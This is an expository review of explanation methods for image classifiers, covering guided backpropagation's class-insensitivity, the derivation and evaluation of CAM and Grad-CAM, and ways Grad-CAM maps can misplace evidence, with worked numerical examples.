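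Adding max-pooling to the random convolutional network also made the deconvnet's picture recognisable, but hardly changed the pictures from the other two methods. With the switches, the deconvnet puts each copy of a filter at the neighbouring patch that the filter matched best, so the copies again point towards the patches on average. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) had already noted that without pooling, the deconvnet shows average features rather than explaining the particular image. This is consistent with the experiments of Springenberg and colleagues, in which the deconvnet failed without switches.

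The same happens in deeper networks. The signal reaching the first convolutional layer from the layers above is a sum of many random terms, and Nie and colleagues show that it behaves approximately like a new set of random weights. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine details of the photograph, while the plain gradient again gave noise.

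### What training changes

The theorem assumes random filters, so it does not apply directly to trained ones. Nie and colleagues argue that with trained filters, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so few of them fire on a patch of plain sky, and that patch disappears from the picture. Higher layers remove more patches. The resulting picture resembles the output of an edge detector with some of the background missing.

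To explain why the class still makes little difference, they picked two random units in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 and found that the weights leading into them had nearly the same distribution. They infer that tracing the signal back from any unit in this layer gives nearly the same picture. If so, it hardly matters how a class combines these units. This is the weakest part of the theory, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but with the large weights on different inputs, so the case for trained networks depends mainly on experiments.

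In the largest of these, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet test images and measured the distance between the two maps. Whether VGG-16 had random or trained weights, the average distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet than for the plain gradient. They conclude that the plain gradient is class-sensitive and the other two are not.

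The conclusion about the plain gradient is less well supported than the one about guided backpropagation, because two noisy maps can differ greatly pixel by pixel even if neither shows anything about its class. This may also explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi found that plain gradients for different units looked much the same, since the specks can differ in detail while covering the same part of the image.

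In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would still see a panda, but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the guided and deconvnet pictures remained almost unchanged even though the label was different, so they cannot explain the label. The change in the saliency map is harder to interpret because, given the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues had found, an equally small alteration that left the label unchanged might also have changed the map.

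Nie and colleagues also tested VGG-16 with trained weights in the early layers and random weights in the rest. As they extended the trained part up to the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, the guided picture lost more of its background. Training the remaining layers made almost no further difference to the picture, including the fully connected layers, which combine the features into class scores.

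They then did the reverse, randomising a single layer of an otherwise trained network. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the picture. Randomising a convolutional layer in the third block produced a clean picture that still showed much of the background, and randomising one in the fifth block produced a clean picture without the background. The early convolutional layers therefore have the most influence on how a guided picture looks.

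### What Sixt and colleagues prove and what they observe

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a wider group of methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including guided backpropagation. Their abstract reports that all the methods they tested except DeepLIFT produce explanations that are independent of the later layers' weights. Their main theorem does not cover guided backpropagation.

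The theorem concerns methods that pass back only positive contributions at every layer, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn. In these methods, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every vector onto the same line, so the starting signal affects only the picture's overall scale and sign.

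The effect appears within a few steps. For example, multiplying the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). A second multiplication gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), and a third gives (14, 13) and (13, 14). The cosine of the angle between the two signals, which is 1 when they point the same way, rises from 0 to 0.8, 0.976 and 0.997.

Guided backpropagation does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. It removes negative signals but keeps the negative weights, so its matrices can have negative entries. Because of the extra ReLU, the backward pass is also no longer a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the result as a different kind of failure, and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory.

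Their own evidence about guided backpropagation comes from experiments, mainly on 200 ImageNet images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that had lost the influence of the later layers scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They also replaced the signal in a late layer with pairs of random vectors and followed these back towards the image. The pairs reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for every modified method except DeepLIFT and one variant of relevance propagation that is equivalent to multiplying the plain gradient by the input. In a third experiment, they randomised the network's weights layer by layer.

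Sixt and colleagues also suggest why researchers had not noticed the problem sooner. Heatmaps have no ground truth, so it is easy to blame the network when one looks unreasonable. Most photographs in the standard image collections also contain only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. The failure becomes obvious only when an image contains evidence for two classes, such as a cat and a dog. They add that the failure may matter less in some medical uses. For signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, local features may be enough, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

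### Can a redrawn image still be informative?

Zheng and colleagues accept that guided pictures resemble the input and barely change when the network's upper layers are randomised, but they draw a more favourable conclusion. They argue that the picture shows the information in the input that the network uses, and that critics have mistaken it for a score of each pixel's importance to the class.

This fits what happens to the background. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the guided picture of a bird includes the surrounding leaves and branches. After training, they fade and the bird's edges remain. Zheng and colleagues explain that the background does not activate units in the higher layers, so its signal is lost in the backward pass. The picture can therefore show which patches the convolutional layers let through, even if it is nearly the same for every class. If a network had learned to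 label birds by the branches, the branches would probably remain.

They also dispute that the upper layers have no influence. Replacing those layers' weights with random ones preserves the guided picture's resemblance to the input, as the theorem predicts. But when they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter, much of the picture's content disappeared. The picture is therefore sensitive to some drastic changes in the upper layers, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish between two classes.

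The phrase "information that the network uses" may also be too strong. A patch has to pass through the convolutional layers to affect the decision, but the fully connected layers may then give it little weight or count it against the winning class. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals that would show this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of heatmaps to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. By that standard, a guided picture is better for showing what the network has detected than why it chose one class over another.

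Zheng and colleagues tried to connect the pictures to decisions by feeding them back into the network. They used a ResNet18, a small network with skip connections that labelled 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They rescaled each guided picture to the range of ordinary pixel values and ran it through the network. Then they compared each last-layer feature's contribution to the class score with its contribution for the original image. The contributions stayed much the same for one group of images and changed considerably for the other. The network made more mistakes on the images whose contributions changed considerably.

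This is evidence that guided pictures contain something relevant to the network's performance. However, Nie and colleagues' theory can explain at least part of the result, because a picture that recovers most of the original image should also produce a similar response. The test compares different images rather than different classes for the same image, so it does not contradict the finding of class-insensitivity.

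## How do CAM and Grad-CAM locate the evidence for a class?

CAM and Grad-CAM add up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, using weights that depend on the class. These maps are coarse, but they still show where in the image each pattern occurs. Guided backpropagation, which follows a signal all the way back to the pixels, produces nearly the same picture for every class.

### Splitting the logit by position

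In AlexNet and VGG-16, fully connected layers follow the last convolution and mix the values from all positions, which makes it hard to trace a class score to a place in the image. Some other networks, including GoogLeNet, use global average pooling: they average each final feature map over all its positions and compute the logits from these averages. This reduces the number of weights and helps prevent overfitting. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that the pooling also makes it easy to see where in the image the evidence for a class lies.

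Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and wₖ the weight that connects map k to the chosen class. The logit is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

This leaves out the constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it made little difference to accuracy. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the logit is also

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), with M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j).

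M is the class activation map. Its average equals the logit, so each position contributes a definite amount, positive or negative, to the score. Zhou and colleagues drew the heatmap by enlarging M to the size of the image.

For example, a network might have two 2×2 feature maps. The first has a 4 at top left and the second has a 2 at bottom right, with zeros everywhere else. The class has a weight of 2 on the first map and −1 on the second. The maps average 1 and 0.5, so the logit is 2·1 − 1·0.5 = 1.5. The CAM has 2·4 = 8 at top left and −1·2 = −2 at bottom right, and its four values also average 1.5.

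A second class with weights of −1 and 2 has a logit of 0. Its map has −4 at top left and 4 at bottom right, which shows that the evidence for and against the class cancels out. The two classes use the same feature maps but get different heatmaps because their weights differ. Zhou and colleagues show this on a photograph of a domed building, in which the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

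The split is exact only for positions in the last feature maps. Each value in those maps depends on a much larger patch of the image than the cell it fills in the enlarged heatmap, so the pixels under a bright cell may not be what made it bright.

The split applies to the logit, not the probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a region that raises every class's logit equally has no effect on the probabilities, yet it can be bright in every map. Subtracting the second map from the first shows why the network preferred the first class in the example. The resulting map has 12 at top left and −6 at bottom right, and its average is 1.5, the difference between the logits. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant, Finer-CAM, that explains such differences between similar classes.

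### Changing the network to fit the method

CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG, added a convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, and trained the networks further on ImageNet. GoogLeNet's last feature maps had only 7 by 7 positions, so they removed some of its later layers to get maps of 14 by 14.

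The finer grid helped to locate objects but made the network a slightly worse classifier. GoogLeNet's top-ranked class was wrong for 31.9% of the validation images before the change and 35.0% after it. AlexNet's error rose the most, from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. A CAM therefore explains the modified network, which may not work in the same way as the original.

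Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest value in each final feature map instead of the average. They expected averaging to work better because it rewards a network for responding to every distinctive part of an object, while the maximum reflects only one. The two versions classified about equally well, but averaging was somewhat better at locating objects. With five guesses allowed, its localization error was 43.0%, compared with 45.3% for the maximum.

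The same derivation works for any linear classifier that takes the averages as input. Zhou and colleagues fitted new classifiers for other tasks without retraining the convolutional layers, and computed maps from the new classifiers' weights. One classifier learned to distinguish 350 street photographs containing text from outdoor scenes, and its maps highlighted the text, although nobody had marked its location. Another identified 200 species of bird. It was right for 63.0% of the test images when it used whole photographs, 67.8% when it used only the part inside a box drawn from the CAM, and 70.5% with boxes drawn by people. The regions the maps highlighted were evidently useful for telling the species apart.

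The class weights can also be interpreted without making a class activation map. For each class, Zhou and colleagues ranked the feature maps by weight and looked at the images that most strongly activated the top ones. For "Lakeland terrier", those maps responded to dogs' faces and body fur, and for "living room", to sofas, tables and fireplaces.

### Replacing the weights with averaged gradients

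In a network with several layers after the last convolution, no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with a gradient. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose an output y, such as the logit of a class.
2. Backpropagate from y to the last convolutional layer. This gives ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), the rate at which y changes with each value in each feature map.
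3. Average these rates over each map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative results to zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected its units to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while retaining information about position. When they used earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps became progressively worse at locating the object.

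The example network averages the first feature map over four positions and multiplies the result by a weight of 2, so the logit's gradient with respect to each value in that map is 2/4 = 0.5. For the second map, the gradient is −1/4 = −0.25. Averaging the gradients within each map changes nothing here, because they are the same at every position. The weighted sum is 0.5·4 = 2 at top left and −0.25·2 = −0.5 at bottom right, which is the CAM divided by 4. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that in any network with CAM's design, the Grad-CAM weights are the class weights divided by the number of positions. Scaling the heatmap for display removes this factor.

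The ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so the finished map no longer shows the evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. In their object localization test, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but someone who wants to know why a logit is low would need the values it removes.

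Grad-CAM works on an existing network without retraining it or making it less accurate. It also works for any output that has a gradient with respect to the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that writes captions, taking the gradient of the whole caption's log probability. For one photograph, the map highlighted the man and the pizza in the caption but not a nearby woman who wasn't in the caption.

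The Grad-CAM paper also applied the method to networks that answer questions about a picture. Asked for the colour of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap, one network answered "red", and the map for that answer highlighted the red lower part. The map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. The paper then compared the maps with records of where people had looked to find the answer, using 1374 pairs of questions and images. The rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would give zero. This agreement is weak, and the comparison is with people, who may not have used the same evidence as the network.

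### What the split no longer guarantees

In a network with CAM's design, the unrectified map predicts how the logit changes when a value in the feature maps is set to zero. Setting the 4 at top left to zero lowers the logit from 1.5 to −0.5, and this drop of 2 equals the Grad-CAM value there.

This is no longer true if a nonlinear layer follows the feature maps. Suppose the network computes the score as

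y = 3 · max(0, F₁ + F₂ − 1),

where F₁ and F₂ are the averages of the two feature maps. For the same image, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0.5, so the score is again 1.5. The gradient is now 0.75 at every position in both maps, and Grad-CAM gives 3 at top left and 1.5 at bottom right. These values add up to 4.5, three times the score. They also make the top left look twice as important as the bottom right, but setting either value to zero switches the ReLU off and lowers the score to 0. The network needs both equally.

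The error arises because the gradient describes only small changes, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues call the Grad-CAM weight a partial linearisation of the layers above the feature maps. Averaging adds another approximation when the gradient varies across a feature map, and can put the bright region in the wrong place. A Grad-CAM map of VGG-16 is therefore an estimate of where the evidence lies, without the exact breakdown of a logit that a CAM gives.

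### Evidence against a class

To show what counts against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient before averaging and leave the other steps unchanged. In the original example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the weighted sum is −2 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right. After the ReLU, only the bottom right remains.

Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations, because removing whatever is in the highlighted region should make the network more confident of the class. It does in the example, where setting the 2 at bottom right to zero raises the logit from 1.5 to 2. In a network with nonlinear layers above the feature maps, this increase is only a prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a cat and a dog but do not report removing the highlighted regions to test this prediction.

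### Adding fine detail with Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map of VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 positions, so it can show that the network's evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat but not whether the stripes mattered. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. The product is zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, so the dog disappears, and the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation but found that it introduced artefacts.

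The Grad-CAM paper takes the visible stripes as a sign that Guided Grad-CAM shows what matters for this particular kind of cat, but the method doesn't support that conclusion. In the paper's own example, the guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" (the dog) are nearly identical, so the difference between the two Guided Grad-CAM images comes almost entirely from the Grad-CAM maps. The stripes could be visible even if the network had ignored them.

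### Finding objects without box labels

Much of the early evidence for CAM and Grad-CAM came from weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on whole-image labels must mark where an object is. To get a box from a CAM, Zhou and colleagues kept the positions above 20% of the map's largest value and drew a box around the largest connected region of them. In the ImageNet competition, a guess is correct only if it names the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough.

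Zhou and colleagues' modified GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9% on the test set with five guesses per image, compared with 46.4% for the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. When they instead used the five guesses to give a tight and a loose box for each of the two top-ranked classes and a loose box for the third, the error fell to 37.1%.

This is close to the 34.2% error that AlexNet achieved after training with box labels, but the comparison favors CAM because AlexNet is the weaker classifier. GoogLeNet trained with box labels had an error of 26.7%. Zhou and colleagues also chose boxes using a method that they had found to improve results on the validation images, which have box labels. The choice of boxes therefore depended on box labels, even though the network was never trained on them.

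Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with CAM and the saliency map on the ImageNet validation images, using VGG-16. CAM needed the modified version of the network, which makes more classification errors.

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
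| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Both methods clearly beat the saliency map. Grad-CAM has the lowest error with one guess, partly because of its classifier, since a misclassified image counts as a failure however good the box is. Among the images that each network classified correctly, CAM found the object in 64.3%, Grad-CAM in 62.5% and the saliency map in 55.8%. Grad-CAM's advantage over CAM therefore came from leaving the network intact, which preserved its classification accuracy, rather than from better maps.

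### Locating an object and explaining a decision

A test on locating objects measures how well a map covers the object, but a faithful map may cover only part of it, or something else entirely. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a network that outlines objects, the network sometimes outlined only people's faces and missed their clothes. They suggest that faces are the most distinctive part of a person. If so, the maps could have been good explanations even though they didn't outline the whole person.

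A change can also improve localisation but make the explanation worse. Selvaraju and colleagues computed the Grad-CAM gradients with the guided rule for ReLUs. The localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but the maps became less class-sensitive. Weaker class sensitivity hardly raises the error in this test, because few ImageNet photographs show objects of two classes.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, but VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, although the probability of "boxer" had fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. They present this as robustness. The result does show that the last feature maps still contained usable information about both animals, but the heatmaps do not explain why the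 network predicted "airliner". Because each heatmap is scaled separately for display, even a class with a probability near zero can get a convincing one.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that whole-image labels may not contain enough information to locate an object. They consider a map that gives each patch of an image the true probability of "duck" given what the patch shows. Ducks usually appear on water, and their feet are often out of sight, so the map may give a patch of water a higher probability than a patch showing feet.

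Suppose the map gives the duck's head 0.9, the water 0.6 and the duck's feet 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 includes the water and excludes the feet, and any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues show that a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background. The map in this example correctly shows the evidence but doesn't outline the duck. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs of water without ducks to the training data, so that water becomes weaker evidence.

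Researchers who reported better localisation than CAM had therefore needed some information about where objects are. Choe and colleagues found that they had usually got it while tuning their methods, for example by choosing a threshold after looking at results or comparing settings on the test images. To make the comparison fair, they proposed several rules:

- Every method gets the same small set of images with marked objects for tuning, and a separate set serves only for the final test.
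- The score measures only whether the map for the correct class finds the object, not whether the network classifies the image correctly.
- The score does not depend on a fixed threshold. For boxes, it uses the best threshold for each method, and for exact outlines it combines the results over all thresholds.

They tested CAM and five later methods with three networks on three image collections. Earlier papers had reported large gains, such as a rise from 49.4% to 62.3% in localisation accuracy on bird photographs. Under the new rules, CAM scored 63.8% on average and the best of the later methods 64.0%. A fixed blob in the centre of every image scored 52.3%. A simple network trained directly on the images set aside for tuning, only five or ten per class, scored 75.7%. Anyone who wants to find objects and has even a few marked images would do better to train on them than to refine a CAM.

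In an extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Choe and colleagues also tested methods designed to explain networks. They used photographs with exact object outlines and smoothed the noisier maps before scoring them. CAM scored 60.5%, integrated gradients 57.5%, the plain gradient 54.8% and guided backpropagation 54.2%. The central blob scored 46.7%. SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient scored only 44.4%, even though its maps look cleaner than the gradient's.

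These scores rank the methods by how well they find objects. The duck example shows why a ranking by faithfulness could differ. Eshghi and colleagues therefore treat localisation and faithfulness as separate measures in their review of 57 CAM-style methods. They add that a CAM can be "faithful to a bad reason", such as the water around a duck.

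## When does a Grad-CAM map point to the wrong place?

Grad-CAM averages the network's gradients, enlarges the resulting map and rescales its brightness for display. Each of these steps can make the map misleading. The brightest region may have contributed nothing to the score or even lowered it, and a class to which the network gives almost no probability can still get a bright map. Grad-CAM is also harder to apply to vision transformers, because they have no convolutional feature maps and researchers must decide what to use instead.

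### Averaging the gradient loses position

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has a single 2×2 feature map, with a 4 at top left, a 2 at bottom right and zeros elsewhere. A fully connected layer turns these values into a class score, using weights of −1 and 1 for the top row and 1 and 3 for the bottom row. The score is −1·4 + 3·2 = 2, so the top left lowered it by 4 and the bottom right raised it by 6.

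The gradient of the score with respect to each value is that value's weight, and the four gradients average 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average, which gives 4 at top left and 2 at bottom right. The heatmap is therefore brightest at top left, although the value there lowered the class score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

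H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j).

This gives −4 and 6 in the example, and the usual ReLU then sets the −4 to zero. Like Grad-CAM, the calculation needs a single backward pass.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when the map uses the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows it. The score of such a network is a sum of weights times feature values, plus a constant. The gradients are the weights, so the entries of H are the terms of that sum, grouped by position. The proof does not cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. HiResCAM can still be wrong, as it is for the earlier network with the score 3 · max(0, F₁ + F₂ − 1). The gradient of that score is the same at every position, so HiResCAM gives the same values as Grad-CAM, 3 and 1.5, although the score is only 1.5.

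In many common networks, the averaging does no harm. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets use global average pooling before a single linear layer, as CAM requires, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

They trained these networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and hand-drawn outlines. They report a distance of zero between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the networks used, and distances between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, because the proof uses its map as the definition of the locations used. Grad-CAM's distances show that the two methods differ on trained networks, but they don't measure how often a person would draw a different conclusion.

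For one photograph, Grad-CAM suggests that the network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the picture also raised the score. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The lungs are the more plausible location, but that doesn't prove that the network used them. The scans are evidence against Grad-CAM only if the network meets the conditions of the HiResCAM proof.

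HiResCAM's maps overlapped the true outlines of objects slightly less than Grad-CAM's did, with an average score of 28.9% compared with 29.4% on the DenseNet and 29.1% compared with 31.8% on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin also showed paid online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, without saying which method had made which. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the named object. For most classes they also found it bigger and smoother. On this network HiResCAM gives the exact breakdown of the score, so the workers usually favored the map that showed that breakdown less accurately.

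Draelos and Carin reject overlap with an object as a test of explanation methods and suggest using it to test the network instead. Once a method has been proven to show which regions the network uses, low overlap is a sign that the network relies on the background.

### A network with a blind strip

A stricter test needs a network that provably ignores part of every image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built one from VGG-16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They removed the last max-pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 positions, and fixed the weights between the lowest nine rows and the first fully connected layer at zero. They then traced the remaining connections back through the convolutions and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, could not affect any class score.

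After training on ImageNet, the network still labelled 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to the object usually being in the middle of ImageNet images.

The test used two sets of 100 images. Each image in the first set joined the top of one photograph of an animal to the bottom of another photograph of the same kind of animal, with the join at the edge of the blind strip. The second set came from an image generator prompted for one animal stacked on top of another, and these images were cropped so that the lower animal was mostly in the strip. A faithful map for the predicted class should leave the strip dark.

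They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values inside the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score 0, and a uniformly bright map would score about 49. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the joined photographs and 21.6 on the generated images, while HiResCAM scored 0 on both.

The cause is again that Grad-CAM uses a single weight for each feature map. For example, a 2×2 feature map might have a 4 at top left and another at bottom left, in a network whose weights are 1 for the two upper positions and 0 for the two lower ones. The gradients average 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a 2. The lower position is highlighted only because the average includes the gradients from the upper half.

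Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, max-pooling and a linear layer that doesn't use the lower half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, in the lower half as well as the upper. The average in the lower half is positive because, with random weights, the weighted sum there is negative as often as positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in Grad-CAM moves the values in the unused half towards zero, but not that most such networks highlight that half. The experiment shows that the problem persists after training.

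Few real networks completely ignore a strip of the image. But any network with a fully connected layer after its convolutions can give the same pattern more weight in one part of the image than in another, and Grad-CAM averages out that difference.

### Enlarging a coarse map

HiResCAM passes the blind-strip test because its gradients in the lowest nine rows are exactly zero. But its enlarged maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence on the score.

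The mismatch comes from drawing a 14-by-14 grid over a 224-by-224-pixel image, so that each cell covers 16 pixels in each direction. The five usable rows of the feature maps cover the top 80 pixel rows, but their values depend on the top 170, because each convolution combines neighbouring values and the part of the image that affects each value grows from layer to layer. An animal's leg at pixel row 130 can therefore raise the score through a cell that appears well above it in the heatmap. A Grad-CAM map of the same network has this error as well as the one caused by averaging.

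One remedy is to compute the map at an earlier layer, where the cells are smaller and each value depends on fewer pixels. Grad-CAM does this badly: as Selvaraju and colleagues found, its maps get worse at locating objects as they move to earlier layers. LayerCAM was designed for the purpose. According to Eshghi and colleagues, it uses the positive gradients at individual positions, which as a formula is

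L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ max(0, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)).

LayerCAM has a separate weight for every position, as HiResCAM does, but it discards negative gradients before adding up the feature maps. Suppose two feature maps both have a value of 4 at the same position, with gradients of 1 and −2. Together they lower the score by 4, and HiResCAM leaves the position dark. LayerCAM drops the second map's gradient and gives the position a value of 4. Guided backpropagation loses evidence against a class in a similar way.

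Moving to earlier layers also brings back the noise of the saliency map, which Eshghi and colleagues list among the weaknesses of gradient-based methods. HiResCAM also loses its guarantee at those layers. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied to the input pixels becomes the gradient multiplied by the input, a map that has the full resolution of the image but is too noisy to distinguish classes in practice. Nobody has found a layer that avoids both problems.

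### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Several well-known variants keep one weight per feature map but calculate it differently. The formulas below follow Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

Grad-CAM++ aims to cover objects more completely, particularly when an image contains several. Its weight is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [y″ / (2y″ + y‴ · ΣAₖ)] · max(0, y′),

where y′, y″ and y‴ are the first three derivatives of the score with respect to Aₖ(i, j), and ΣAₖ is the sum of the feature map's values. In a ReLU network, the logit is linear around almost any input, so its higher derivatives are zero and the fraction is undefined. The formula does work for a curved function of the logit, such as its exponential. If the logit has gradient g at a position, the fraction becomes 1/(2 + g · ΣAₖ), which reduces the influence of large positive gradients. Negative gradients count as zero.

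Score-CAM does without gradients. It enlarges each feature map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that only the parts where the pattern occurs stay bright. The network then scores each masked image, and the weights are

αₖ = exp(yₖ) / Σₘ exp(yₘ),

where yₖ is the class score for the image masked with feature map k. The full formula first subtracts the score of a baseline image, but this cancels out. These weights are always positive. A pattern that counts against the class therefore still adds brightness to the map, if only a little.

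Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and records the effect:

αₖ = (y − yₖ) / y,

where yₖ is now the score with feature map k set to zero. This measures the real effect of removing a pattern, including any nonlinearity above it. But the method then multiplies the weight by the feature map, which counts the strength of the pattern twice. In the two-map network used earlier to explain CAM, the top left contributed 2 to the logit and the bottom right −0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1 in size. Ablation-CAM gives 5.33 and −0.67, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though CAM is exact for that network. Dividing by y also causes trouble when the logit is zero or negative.

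Both gradient-free methods are slow because they need a forward pass for every feature map. For the network with the blind strip, that means 256 passes per image, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The next table shows the result of applying each method to the single feature map from the start of this section, where the top left lowered the score and the bottom right raised it. Brightness values are scaled so that the largest is 1. The last column shows the blind-strip scores on the joined photographs.

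| Method | Weights | Top left | Bottom right | Blind-strip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One per feature map | 1 | 0.5 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | One per feature map | 1 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| Score-CAM | One per feature map | 1 | 0.5 | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | One per feature map | 1 | 0.5 | 21.0 |
| LayerCAM | One per position | 0 | 1 | Not tested |
| HiResCAM | One per position | 0 | 1 | 0 |

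With only one feature map, no choice of positive weight can change which position is brighter. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps whose errors may partly cancel, but the first four methods still have blind-strip scores far from zero. LayerCAM should do as well as HiResCAM on that test because the gradients it uses are zero in the same nine rows.

Choosing the weights by their effect on the prediction doesn't solve the problem either. Opti-CAM searches for the weights whose map, laid over the image as a mask, gives the highest class score. Its result, 32.7, was worse than Grad-CAM's. One likely reason is that the class score doesn't depend on the pixels in the blind strip, so making the map bright there doesn't lower the score.

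### A convincing map for an absent class

Software usually divides a Grad-CAM map by its largest value before displaying it, so the brightest point is always 1, whether the evidence is strong or negligible. In the two-map network, the second class had a logit of 0 because a contribution of −1 cancelled one of 1. The ReLU removes the negative part and the rescaling brightens the rest, so the map for this class has one cell at full brightness, as does the map for the first class, which had a logit of 1.5.

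VGG-16 classified an altered photograph containing a dog as an airliner, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness. One could equally call it a failure, because the map doesn't show that the network gave "boxer" a probability of only 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰.

On the robustness reading, the alteration left the evidence for a dog intact and added stronger evidence for an airliner, which is possible. The probabilities of the two classes imply that the "airliner" logit exceeded the "boxer" logit by about 46, but they don't show whether one rose or the other fell. If the boxer logit hardly changed, its Grad-CAM map should stay the same, because the map explains only that logit. Checking this would require comparing the boxer logit and the unscaled map before and after the alteration, but Selvaraju and colleagues report only the probabilities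 and the finished maps.

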